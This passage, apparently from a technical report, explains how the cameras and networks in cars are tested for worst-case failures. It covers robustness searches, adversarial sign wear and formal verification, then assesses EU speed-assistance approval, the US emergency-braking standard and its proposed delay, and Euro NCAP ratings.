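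Finding one bad setting proves that the network can fail on a picture, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the picture is safe, because it may have missed one. The measured worst-case accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. If the network fails on a sign at 1% of the settings in *S*, 20 random tries have an 18% chance of finding a failure, while 450 tries have a 99% chance. Two results are comparable only if the testers used the same range of settings and searched it equally thoroughly.

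The label must also remain correct for the altered picture. If the fog is so thick that nobody could read the sign, a wrong answer reveals no special weakness in the network.

### Graded changes to traffic signs

The simplest tool is a set of perturbations with adjustable strength. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) applied them to two sign classifiers in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, part of a project led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Both networks were trained on the 43 categories of a German traffic-sign dataset. The larger one, which was first trained on a general image collection, classified 99.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 97.4% for the smaller one, which was trained only on signs.

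The researchers applied noise, blur, rotation, brightness changes and other perturbations, each up to a fixed limit. For each one they reported a robustness score, which is the worst-case accuracy on only the pictures that the network reads correctly when unaltered. For example, a score of 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees means that for 13.5% of those pictures, they found a rotation that made the network misread the picture. If the network's ordinary accuracy is 99.0%, its worst-case accuracy over all pictures is 85.6%.

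Both networks scored at least 93.9% on random noise, rotation, and uniform changes in brightness or hue. They did much worse when the researchers brightened some parts of a picture and darkened others, as reflections and shade can do. Both had very low robustness to a single sticker when the search could vary its position, size and angle.

Combined changes caused failures that the separate tests had not revealed. The score was 94.7% when the researchers shifted the sign within the picture, 93.0% when they rescaled it, and 85.5% when they allowed both. This means 5.3% of the pictures failed the shifting test and 7.0% failed the rescaling test, at most 12.3% in total, while 14.5% failed the combined test. If the searches were equally thorough, at least 2.2% of the pictures passed both separate tests but failed the combined one.

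Berghoff and colleagues also examined what the images the network failed on had in common, and found groups such as images with direct sunlight or very low brightness. Engineers can add these conditions to their list of known hazards. The scores do not measure how any car on sale performs. The researchers had few resources for training and expect manufacturers' networks to be more robust.

### Steering with altered pictures

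In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied the same idea to other driving tasks. They collected 38 kinds of perturbation from earlier research and kept 32 that left the scene recognisable and ran fast enough for a simulator. Each perturbation had five levels of strength. They set the highest level by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

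The tests covered two networks. One does semantic segmentation, labeling every pixel of a computer-generated street scene as road, vehicle and so on. Its score was the intersection over union, averaged over the classes. The other network steers a simulated car and controls its speed. In each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, it drove on ten roads at each of the five strengths, or 50 drives per perturbation. Without perturbations, it completed every road in both simulators.

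| Perturbation | Segmentation score (0.66 without changes) | Completed drives in Udacity | Completed drives in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

No perturbation is the worst for every task. Scattered pixels greatly damaged segmentation and barely affected steering, while snow did the opposite in Udacity. The table shows that engineers cannot apply one network's ranking of dangerous conditions to another. Because the two tasks used different networks, it does not show how segmentation errors would affect a car that relied on segmentation.

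The two simulators also give different results. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulators model a car's motion differently. A failure that appears in only one simulator may therefore be caused by that simulator.

The percentages are averages over five strengths, so they understate the worst result. Scattered pixels lowered the segmentation score to 0.41 on average but to 0.21 at full strength.

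### Guided search in a simulator

Lambertenghi and colleagues could try every strength of every perturbation on every road because that took only about 1,600 drives per simulator. If a tester varies five quantities, including the sun, the road and the speed, and tries 20 values of each, the 3.2 million combinations would take three years to run at 30 seconds each.

Testers can instead let earlier results guide the search. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite 15 works on generating driving tests, including some that use genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm might start with 50 random scenarios and score each by how close the car came to leaving its lane. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios, mixes their settings, changes a few settings at random, and runs the 50 new scenarios this produces. After 40 rounds it has run 2,000 drives, which take about 17 hours.

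Searching in rounds works well when danger builds up gradually. If the car drifts further from the centre of the lane as the sun gets lower, each round can improve on the previous one. But if the network misreads a scene only at one exact angle, results from neighbouring angles don't reveal the problem, and the search may miss it.

A simulator also lets errors accumulate. A small steering mistake moves the car and changes the next image, which may cause a larger mistake. Fixed photographs cannot reproduce this, and Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tests on recorded images missed failures of the complete system. However, a simulator can produce only the objects and lighting that its designers built in.

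### Realistic wear on traffic signs

Artificial fog and noise follow formulas written by engineers. An image generator learns its changes from photographs, so it can imitate damage that is hard to describe in a formula, such as rust, cracks and peeling paint. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded generators from their tests because the candidates distorted whole street scenes. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a generator for the narrower task of making signs look damaged, with a method they call AdvWT.

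The generator was trained on 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. It learned to store the appearance of damage separately from the sign, as a list of numbers called a style code. During training, it also had to recover the original sign from the damaged version, which discouraged it from turning an 80 into a 60.

The search for misleading damage then works as follows:

1. The computer picks a random style code and applies that damage to a clean sign.
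2. It changes the code slightly in 30 different ways and runs the classifier on all 30 pictures.
3. If the classifier misreads one of them, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, the computer keeps the version with the lowest confidence in the correct label, allows somewhat larger changes, and tries again, for up to 15 rounds.

A search tries at most 450 variations of a sign. It uses only the classifier's confidence scores, so the tester doesn't need access to its weights.

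Irshad and colleagues tested eight classifiers on two collections of signs, one with 604 test signs in 14 categories and the other with 309 in ten. On average, the search found damage that misled the classifier for 91.4% of the signs in the first collection and 93.3% in the second. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, fell from 96.5% to 4.6% on the first collection and from 99.6% to 1.3% on the second.

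These rates depend on how much the search is allowed to change the damage. The researchers set that limit at the level where the search succeeded on about 98% of the test signs, rather than deriving it from measurements of real signs, so a high success rate was partly built into the experiment.

Thirty-two people rated how natural the pictures looked, from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic). Real signs averaged 4.17 and the artificially worn ones 3.66, compared with 2.17 for signs altered by a laser beam and 1.66 for signs altered by artificial shadows. But a sign that looks natural can still be very rare. On photographs of signs with real damage, a network without special training was right 90.1% of the time. So although misleading wear exists for nearly every sign in these collections, ordinary wear usually does not mislead the network. These results do not show how often misleading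 wear occurs on roads.

Damage designed for one classifier also fooled others, but less often. The average success rate on the other seven ranged from 45% to 64% in the first collection and from 28% to 41% in the second, depending on which classifier was used for the search. An inspector without access to a supplier's network could therefore run the search on a substitute, but would probably miss many of the failures that a direct search would find.

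The researchers also printed clean and altered 50 km/h signs and photographed them with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from several distances and angles. The classifier still misread altered signs, but the researchers give only examples, not a failure rate. They tested classifiers without the detector and tracker that a car would use.

### What adversarial examples show

A search that can change every pixel separately may fool a network with alterations that people barely notice. Berghoff and colleagues ran such a search on two networks, with a small limit on the change to each pixel. The smaller network still got about half of the pictures right. The larger one got almost none right, even though it was more accurate on ordinary pictures, so high accuracy on them doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case.

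The same networks coped well with random noise. A simplified calculation shows why the results can differ so much. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every pixel changes by one unit. If the directions of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 1. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, it moves by 100.

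Adversarial examples show how small a change is enough to make a network fail when someone can choose the change. The changes that rain and dirt make to an image are not selected to cause errors, so a poor result on adversarial examples does not by itself predict failures in bad weather.

### Proving that no failure exists

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. Formal verification can sometimes settle whether one exists within a stated range of pixel values. A program calculates with the whole range at once, rather than testing pictures one at a time, and tries to prove that no picture within it changes the network's answer.

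Suppose pixel *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. If a filter calculates *2a − b*, its result lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The program uses this range to calculate the ranges for the next layer, and continues to the end of the network. If the lowest possible score for "60" is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, the network labels every picture within the original pixel ranges "60".

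The calculated ranges become too wide. Suppose two filters both copy *a*, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but a program that tracks only the two ranges, each from 0.4 to 0.6, gets a result between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers this extra width adds up until the ranges for different labels overlap, and the program cannot determine which label scores highest.

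The program can then divide the problem into cases. Many networks replace negative results with zero at each layer, so when a result could be either negative or positive, the program considers each possibility separately. With 20 uncertain results there can be about a million cases, and with 40 about a trillion. Better methods rule out many cases early, but verification still works best for small networks and small changes, because larger networks contain more of these results and wider ranges leave more of them uncertain.

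Programs that verify neural networks compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes verification as an open problem. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines range calculations with division into cases. Programs earn 10 points for each correct answer and lose 150 for each wrong one.

Traffic signs have been part of the competition since 2023. *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) presents the sign-reading task as more complex than the competition's other image tasks, because it combines many parameters with large pictures. The task is nevertheless much smaller than road-sign recognition in a car:

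- It has three networks with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, most or all of which can only be +1 or −1.
- They classify pictures between 30 and 64 pixels across that already show a sign, so no detector is involved.
- There are three photographs for each network and five limits on how much each pixel may change, which gives 45 questions.
- A program has at most 480 seconds for each question.

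Even if a program proved all 45 cases, the proofs would cover only small changes to nine photographs. They would, however, cover more variations than any search could try. A colour picture 64 pixels square contains 12,288 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of possible pictures has more than 5,800 digits.

The competition's object detector is a simplified version of YOLO that takes pictures 52 pixels square. The program must prove that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the right object. If a camera frame 1,920 pixels wide were shrunk to this size, the sign in the earlier example, which spanned 20 pixels at 30 metres, would be about half a pixel wide. In another task, the camera moves inside a room, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

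Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this usually lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues tested a network that sorts 32-pixel pictures into ten classes. It was correct on 83.5% of ordinary pictures, and a verifier could prove it correct on 66.0% for any change of up to 0.8% of the brightness scale in each pixel. A version trained for changes of up to 3.1% was correct on 57.2%, with 35.5% proved.

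A proof also covers only what the tester could express in mathematics. Berghoff and colleagues noted in 2021 that most methods dealt with changes to individual pixels and that even rotation was hard to handle. They warned that such proofs could give a false sense of security if nobody tested other conditions. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers assume exact numbers, while computers round them. Even within the stated range, a result very close to the boundary may therefore change when the network runs on different hardware.

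### A trial audit in Germany

Worst-case tests can lead to a decision only if somebody sets a pass mark. In 2023 the BSI, the testing company TÜViT and the car supplier ZF published a trial of how an audit might set one. Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues drew up 50 requirements in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* and tried three of them on a sign classifier they had trained for the purpose.

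For each requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the test, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. One requirement is that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. The researchers took heavy rain as the worst case and required an accuracy above 90%. They added artificial rain to 2,580 pictures, and the network failed with an accuracy of about 79%. When they used an adversarial attack as the worst case instead, accuracy fell to about 21%.

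The 90% threshold was only an example, and the researchers say that experts would have to justify both the threshold and the realism of the rain. Their "worst case" is also milder than the definition given earlier, because they measured average accuracy under one harsh condition and did not search for the most misleading rain for each picture. Such a search over rain of the same kind could not have raised the result above 79%.

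The same network met another requirement, that its decisions be based on the right part of the picture. The auditors examined heat maps for 60 pictures from each of the 43 categories and found that the network relied mainly on the centre of the sign. This check cannot rule out misreadings, because heat maps in Irshad and colleagues' experiments showed that a classifier relied on the meaningful parts of worn signs while giving the wrong answer.

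The network also met the third requirement, that the training, test and evaluation data be independent. The trial shows that this kind of audit is workable. It reveals little about signs on real roads, because the researchers used a standard network trained without altered pictures and tested it without a detector.

### How much the tester still has to guess

Engineers who prefer a list of known hazards can object that a search still relies on guesswork, because someone has to choose the kinds of change and their limits. A search that varies only fog and brightness will never reveal that the camera cannot read a flickering LED sign.

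This objection is correct, since a search finds unknown failures only within known kinds of change. Searching is still useful. In Berghoff and colleagues' test, the network failed on combinations of shifting and rescaling that testing each change alone had not exposed. Generators reduce the guesswork further by learning the changes from photographs, but they can learn only from damage that somebody has photographed. Irshad and colleagues say that large collections of labelled damage are scarce, and that their generator may fit too closely to the patterns in its training images.

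A search can also report failures under changes that would not occur on a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues use false colours, for example, which can involve swapping the red, green and blue parts of the picture. They acknowledge that many of their perturbations are unnatural but argue that such changes are still useful for improving the network.

### Retraining on the failures

To retrain a network, engineers add the altered pictures to its training data with the correct labels and continue training. This adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on those pictures.

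Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained both of their networks on perturbed pictures, then tested them in simulated weather that was not in the training data. The segmentation score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. The steering network left the road on 6 test roads in fog, down from 12, on 3 in rain, down from 8, and on 3 in snow, down from 9. These counts are more reliable than the paper's success rates, some of which do not match them. In the darkest condition, for example, the reported success rate rises from 5% to 85%, but failures fall only from 7 to 2.

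The perturbations may not account for all of the improvement. Retraining also gave the networks new scenes or roads, and the study has no comparison group that received the same additions without perturbations. Failures fell in clear weather too, from 5 to 3. The car's side-to-side movement in clear weather rose from 2.3% to 5.2% after retraining, but this measure covers only completed drives, and the retrained car may have completed harder roads.

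Irshad and colleagues added artificial wear to half of their training pictures. This raised accuracy on photographs of real damaged signs from 90.1% to 95.4%, more than halving the error rate. Training with ordinary perturbations such as blur and noise raised accuracy to only 93.4%. Seong Tae Kim, an associate professor and one of the researchers, told Awan that reliable AI "requires more than improving average performance" and that developers must keep looking for failures (*SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness*, 2026).

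Retraining reduced the weakness that the search had exposed but did not remove it. Under attack with artificial wear, the ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 50.7% on the first collection and from 1.3% to 36.4% on the second. Some pattern of wear still misled the retrained network on about half of the signs in the first collection and nearly two thirds in the second.

Once engineers have trained a network on images it got wrong, they can no longer use those images as independent evidence. A good score on them may mean that the network has learned to handle worn signs in general, or only that it has learned those particular images. Engineers can reuse them to check that later updates do not bring back the old errors, but to support a claim about safety, they need to test the network on images that played no part in its development.

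An independent test needs more than new image files. Alagarswamy and colleagues warn against splitting images from a video of one scene between the training and test data, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The same applies to using one photograph with light fog for training and with slightly denser fog for testing. Lambertenghi and colleagues came closer to an independent test by training on perturbations and testing on different roads and simulated weather, as did Irshad and colleagues by using real damage.

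A test can also lose its independence without any retraining. Suppose a team has 20 networks that would each read 90% of signs correctly in the long run, and tests them all on the same 500 signs. Chance alone moves each score by a percentage point or so. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about 92.5%. If the team picks that network and reports its score, it overstates the network's accuracy, even though none of the networks trained on the test signs.

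Developers therefore need one set of pictures for searching and retraining, and another that they leave untouched until the design is final. If the network fails the final test and they use the result to improve it, they need a new untouched set for the next test. A manufacturer that updates its cars' software several times a year would have to keep collecting pictures of new signs and roads, or rely on an outside tester who keeps the test pictures secret.

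## The case for testing the finished car on tracks and roads

Regulators and rating bodies already act as outside testers, but they test complete cars rather than pictures. They drive a car past real signs or towards a dummy pedestrian and record what it does. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, which is official permission to sell a model after such tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards. Rating bodies such as Euro NCAP, which gives star ratings to new cars in Europe, cannot stop a sale, but buyers can use their results to compare cars.

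Supporters of whole-car testing argue that a perception error matters only if it changes what the car does. Suppose two cars approach a dummy at 50 km/h, and each needs 12 metres to stop once it brakes. The first car's detector finds the dummy at 30 metres, but its software takes one second to confirm the detection before braking. The car covers 14 metres in that time and stops 4 metres from the dummy. The second car's detector finds the dummy only at 25 metres, but a radar confirms it within 0.2 seconds, and the car stops 10 metres away. A test of the detectors alone would rank the first car higher, even though the second stops farther from the dummy.

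A public test also holds every manufacturer to the same threshold, whereas under ISO 21448 each manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria, and the result of a search for failures depends on which changes the tester allows. Track testers can work with a dummy and a track, without the supplier's training data or the network's weights. However, a failed test does not show which part of the car was at fault.

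### Networks without a separate sign detector

Some newer systems use end-to-end networks, which are another reason to test the whole car. These networks take in camera images and output a steering command or a path for the car to follow. The end-to-end steering network that Lambertenghi and colleagues tested in simulators produced no boxes or labels, so testers could not calculate its precision or recall on signs and could only observe how it drove.

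The argument matters most for companies that promote end-to-end driving, such as Tesla and the British firm Wayve. In its 2024 release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving system, Tesla described a single end-to-end network for city streets that replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. But Tesla's cars still show the surrounding vehicles and lanes on the screen, so a tester could compare some of the software's output with the road.

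The argument is weak for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), because EU rules require the car to show the driver the speed limit it has determined. Even a car with an end-to-end network therefore has to produce a number that testers can check. Testers can also search for failures in a system that has no detector, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did with their steering network.

### The EU approval test for speed assistance

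The EU test is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which has applied since July 2022. An independent testing organisation, called a technical service, checks in three ways whether the car knows the speed limit:

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Signs with a number | At least three different signs, fixed and electronic, that the technical service selects and places | The correct limit for every sign, at most 2 seconds after the car passes it |
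| Signs without a valid number | At least three signs, such as a town entry or the end of a limit | The same |
| Drive on public roads | 400 km by day and night | The correct limit for 90% of the distance, and for 80% on each type of road |

The first test checks whether the car recognises temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. The signs must not be in the car's map when the test begins, and on a public road they must differ from the usual ones. The driver passes each sign faster than the speed it shows.

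The two seconds start when the car passes the sign, and at 100 km/h the car covers 56 metres in that time. If it then has to warn the driver with a sound, the regulation allows more time, depending on how far the car is over the limit. A car at 100 km/h in a 60 km/h zone must sound the warning within three more seconds, so it may be 139 metres past the sign before the driver hears anything.

The road drive follows a loop through towns, country roads and motorways, with at least a quarter of the distance on each. Darkness must make up at least 15%. The technical service may stop after 300 km if the score has settled, which means that it varied by no more than 5% over the last 50 km. It calculates the score as

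*TP_D = d_correct / d_total × 100%*

where *d_correct* is the distance driven with the correct limit and *d_total* is the whole distance that counts. A car could pass with these results:

| Road type | Distance | Distance with the correct limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 100 km | 80 km | 80% |
| Country roads | 100 km | 88 km | 88% |
| Motorways | 200 km | 192 km | 96% |
| Total | 400 km | 360 km | 90% |

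The test has no separate pass mark for night driving. Suppose 60 of the 200 motorway kilometres fall at night and the car shows the wrong speed limit on 40 of those 60. If it makes no other mistakes, it scores 80% on motorways and 90% overall. It passes, although it was wrong for two thirds of the motorway distance it drove at night.

A score based on distance also gives little weight to short stretches. An 800-metre stretch of roadworks with a lower limit makes up 0.2% of a 400 km route, so a car could miss several such signs with little effect on its score. The test with placed signs partly makes up for this, but it may include as few as three signs with numbers.

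### What the approval test leaves out

The requirements apply only in fairly good conditions. The sign must meet the national standard, stand in the right place, and be free of serious damage, leaves, snow and dirt. The driver must have a clear view of it for at least one second. The requirements do not apply in fog, heavy rain or snow, or in "direct blinding sunlight".

The earlier example combined a temporary 60 sign, an outdated map and low winter sun. The EU test covers the first two but not the sun. The car must show a failure warning if something blocks the camera, but the regulation exempts temporary obstructions and lists sun glare as an example.

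A car can meet the European standard and still get some signs or limits wrong. The Japanese framework rated flickering LED displays as a major cause of trouble for cameras. The European Commission's catalogue of signs puts the requirement on the signs, which must refresh at least 1,000 times a second so that cameras can capture them, and a car that cannot read a slower sign still passes. An ISA system may also ignore conditions that change a national limit. In France, the motorway limit drops from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a system that cannot take rain into account may go on showing 130.

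During the road drive, the technical service does not count signs that are partly hidden, turned the wrong way, missing or ambiguous. It may also disregard a false reading caused by a stationary, realistic picture of a sign. This exception does not cover a speed sticker on a moving lorry.

The exclusions favour the manufacturer, who can ask the technical service to count an excluded stretch on which the car was right. Suppose 20 km of a 400 km route are excluded because the signs are hidden, and the car shows the correct limit on half of that. On the other 380 km it is right for 341 km, or 89.7%, just below the 90% it needs to pass. If the technical service also counts the 10 excluded km where the car was right, the result becomes 351 of 390 km, or exactly 90%, and the car passes even though it was right for less than 88% of the full route.

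Most of these limits exist because a manufacturer that fails the test cannot sell the model, so the result has to depend on the car and not on the weather that day. Under the regulation, a car should pass or fail because of its technical performance and not because of "an extreme route choice". In worst-case evaluation, testers choose extreme conditions on purpose. A test that is fair and repeatable enough to have legal force will tend to be milder than the conditions cars meet on the road.

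The EU approval process covers hard cases mostly through document review. The manufacturer must identify challenging situations in the EU's member states and show by analysis how the system handles them. The technical service, an outside body, then judges whether the manufacturer has taken reasonable steps, without test-driving the car in those situations. For these cases, approval relies on a list of known hazards much like the one in ISO 21448.

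### Combining the camera with the map

The regulation does not require a camera. A system may determine the speed limit from signs, signals sent by road equipment, a map, or a combination of these. The Commission describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and digital maps as the most reliable option.

A car that relied on a stored map alone would fail the test with placed signs, because the map does not contain them. Without a camera, it could pass only if it received the information from another source, such as other vehicles that had just read the sign. But in the 400 km drive, the car may use any information available to it. A good map can supply the limit on most of the route, so a score of 90% is weak evidence of how many signs the camera read.

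Maps also go out of date. The manufacturer must keep the system as reliable as required for at least 14 years after building the car. It must offer map updates at least once a year, which are free for the first seven years. After that the owner may have to pay, and an owner who stops updating depends more and more on the camera.

When no limit is available because a sign is hidden, missing or ambiguous, the car must make this clear to the driver. It may still show an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside it. A similar "limit unknown" message would have helped in the winter-sun example, but the rule does not cover glare.

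### Emergency braking under the US standard

ISA tests check whether the car shows a number. AEB tests check whether it hits something. In 2024 the US regulator, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which applies to new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises its main requirements:

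- The car must avoid a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h).
- It must brake automatically for a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).
- It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness.

The first requirement is difficult for the camera to meet. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a car at 100 km/h needs about 48 metres to stop. If the system takes half a second to recognise a stationary vehicle ahead and apply the brakes, the car travels another 14 metres, so the system has to start recognising the vehicle about 62 metres away. At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide spans only 29 pixels if the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

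Between 62 and 90 mph, the car has to brake but does not have to avoid the collision. Even late braking makes the collision less severe. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 90 mph and starts to brake 60 metres away hits it at about 57 mph, with roughly 60% less energy than if it had not braked.

A car could pass all these tests by braking whenever its detector reports anything, so the standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake hard in either test.

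Two scenes are a small sample of what a car can misread. Truck drivers have told US officials about false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a bend, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report in a magazine for truckers. NHTSA has also been investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in their lane with nothing in front of them. FMVSS 127 does not apply to trucks this heavy, but cars encounter shadows and guardrails just as often.

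A published test can still contain errors. In November 2024, NHTSA corrected one in the scenario where an obstruction hides a pedestrian who is about to cross (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

### Fitted to nearly every car, but weak in the dark

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is already common in the United States because 20 manufacturers voluntarily committed in 2016 to fit it, before any law required them to. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that they have now met the commitment's last goal, which covers heavier pickups and vans.

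Tests of finished cars can show how well AEB works, which a count of the cars that have it cannot. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) cites IIHS tests of pedestrian braking on 2023 models. Only 11% of the systems avoided the dummy in every test condition, and 17% did so in all the daytime tests. About three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen after dark.

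These figures support the case for testing the finished car. Every one of those systems met the voluntary commitment simply by being installed, and a buyer could not have told the good ones from the bad by reading the brochure. The figures also depend on a strict criterion, which counts a car that touched the dummy once, at low speed, as a failure along with a car that never braked.

### The proposal to delay the US deadline

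Under the 2024 rule, most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. Jacob (2026) notes in *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* that the current dates remain in force until the agency completes the process.

Some trade publications, including Land Line and FenderBender (*Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*), mistakenly reported the delay as already decided. NHTSA's own press release could lead readers to the same mistake. It is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but its opening sentence says only that the agency "moved to extend" the deadline.

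NHTSA based the proposal partly on tests of finished cars. Preliminary results for 2025 models in its New Car Assessment Program, the US government's star-rating program, showed that current automatic emergency braking (AEB) systems do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. In its notice, quoted by Land Line, the agency concludes that it is uncertain whether the fleet can comply in time. It is concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore could not sell them. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may deviate from the target, and set procedures for checking that a car detects a fault in its AEB and alerts the driver.

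The car manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. According to a Reuters report in French, Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the group considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. Its president, John Bozzella, predicts that without substantial changes the standard will make cars brake unpredictably, and that manufacturers may withdraw some models. The prediction about braking concerns false positives. To avoid a stopped car at 62 mph, the system has to decide to brake while the car is still small in the picture, and the earlier it decides, the more often it will be wrong. How often would depend on the system, and two false-activation scenes are too few to measure it.

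CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that safety groups oppose the proposal and call it an unnecessary delay. The National Consumers League (2026) describes automatic emergency braking as lifesaving and stresses that it reduces front-to-rear crashes and protects pedestrians.

The harm from waiting is hard to estimate. NHTSA estimated earlier that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Two years at that rate would come to 720 lives, but this figure is crude because the estimate describes the rule in full effect. Older cars take decades to leave the road, and manufacturers may improve their systems before the deadline. NHTSA put the rule's cost at $354 million a year and its net benefits at between $5.8 billion and $7.3 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes.

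The test results show that many current cars would probably fail, which supports NHTSA's concern about the deadline. They also show that cars on sale today perform poorly in the dark, when most pedestrian deaths occur, even though nearly all of them have AEB. The results do not settle the dispute, because whether a firm date would speed up improvements or only take models off the market depends on engineering and prices, which track tests do not measure.

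### Star ratings in Europe

Legal standards set a minimum, and safety ratings reward manufacturers who exceed it. Since 2026 Euro NCAP has scored new cars in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection, and post-crash safety. The first two include the camera functions.

For crash avoidance, testers drive the car towards dummy pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicles at a range of speeds, and repeat some of the pedestrian tests at night. In the lane tests, they let the car drift towards a marking or the edge of the road and check whether it steers back in time. The safe-driving score covers how well the car informs the driver of the speed limit and monitors the driver's attention.

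Testing at a range of speeds distinguishes between cars better than a single pass mark does. If one car avoids a dummy at up to 40 km/h and another at up to 60 km/h, both may meet a legal minimum of 40 km/h, but their ratings will differ. Weather is harder to include. Track tests of emergency braking have traditionally required a dry surface and good visibility, because testers cannot reproduce the same rain for each manufacturer's car.

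Ratings can also rest on a manufacturer's own statement instead of an independent test. In the US programme, NHTSA (2025) postponed new driver-assistance tests to the 2027 model year. For 2026 models, it gives credit if the manufacturer attests that the car would pass. This treats all manufacturers alike, but it removes the outside check, which is the main reason to trust a public test.

### Approving systems that steer continuously

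Short tests with a clear result suit speed-sign recognition and emergency braking, but not a system that steers and controls speed for an hour. The United Nations adopted Regulation 171 for such systems in 2024, and many countries, including the EU's members, use it for type approval. It covers driver control assistance systems, in which the driver stays responsible throughout.

Under the regulation, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation, tests the car on a track and drives it on public roads. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor the system and report safety-critical events. The car must check that the driver remains engaged. If the system requires hands on the wheel and the driver lets go for more than a few seconds, the car must give increasingly strong warnings. The manufacturer's advertising must not exaggerate what the system can do.

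Regulation 171 therefore relies more on overall judgement than the ISA test, which gives a percentage that anyone can recalculate. An authority that drives a steering system through a city has to decide how many driver interventions are too many, and whether a smooth drive reflects a good system or light traffic.

Tesla has sought EU approval for its supervised driving system through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. It has relied on Regulation 171 and, for functions the regulation does not cover, on an EU exemption for new technology. Under this exemption, one country can grant a provisional approval valid only on its own territory. Other countries may accept it or wait for a decision at EU level. The manufacturer has to show through tests that the system is at least as safe as the existing rules require.

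A road test in one country covers only that country's signs, markings and driving habits, so an authority elsewhere has to judge how far the result applies there. The system may also encounter conditions that the first drives did not include. In October 2024, for instance, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes of Tesla's driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust.

### Tuning the car to the test

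The main weakness of a public test is that manufacturers know what is in it. They can tune a car to the dummy, speeds and lighting in the protocol and neglect everything else. In the worst case they cheat, as US authorities revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had done by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and cut their pollution only during it.

A camera system can be fitted too closely to its test. A network might learn the outline of the standard test dummy better than the outlines of real people, who carry bags and push prams. For intelligent speed assistance (ISA), the manufacturer and the technical service agree beforehand on a rough plan of the 400 km test route. The regulation forbids the manufacturer to prepare a learning system by driving the car on any part of the route, but it does not mention corrections to the map of those roads.

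Testers reply that they can publish the rules without fixing every detail in advance. In the ISA test, the technical service selects the signs and puts them in places where the map has none, so the manufacturer cannot prepare for a particular sign. A rating body can test at many speeds and revise its protocol every few years, and authorities can test cars again after they go on sale. Testers can also argue that the tests are partly meant to make manufacturers tune their cars. If a manufacturer improves its cars' night braking to gain a star, pedestrians benefit as long as the test dummy resembles them.

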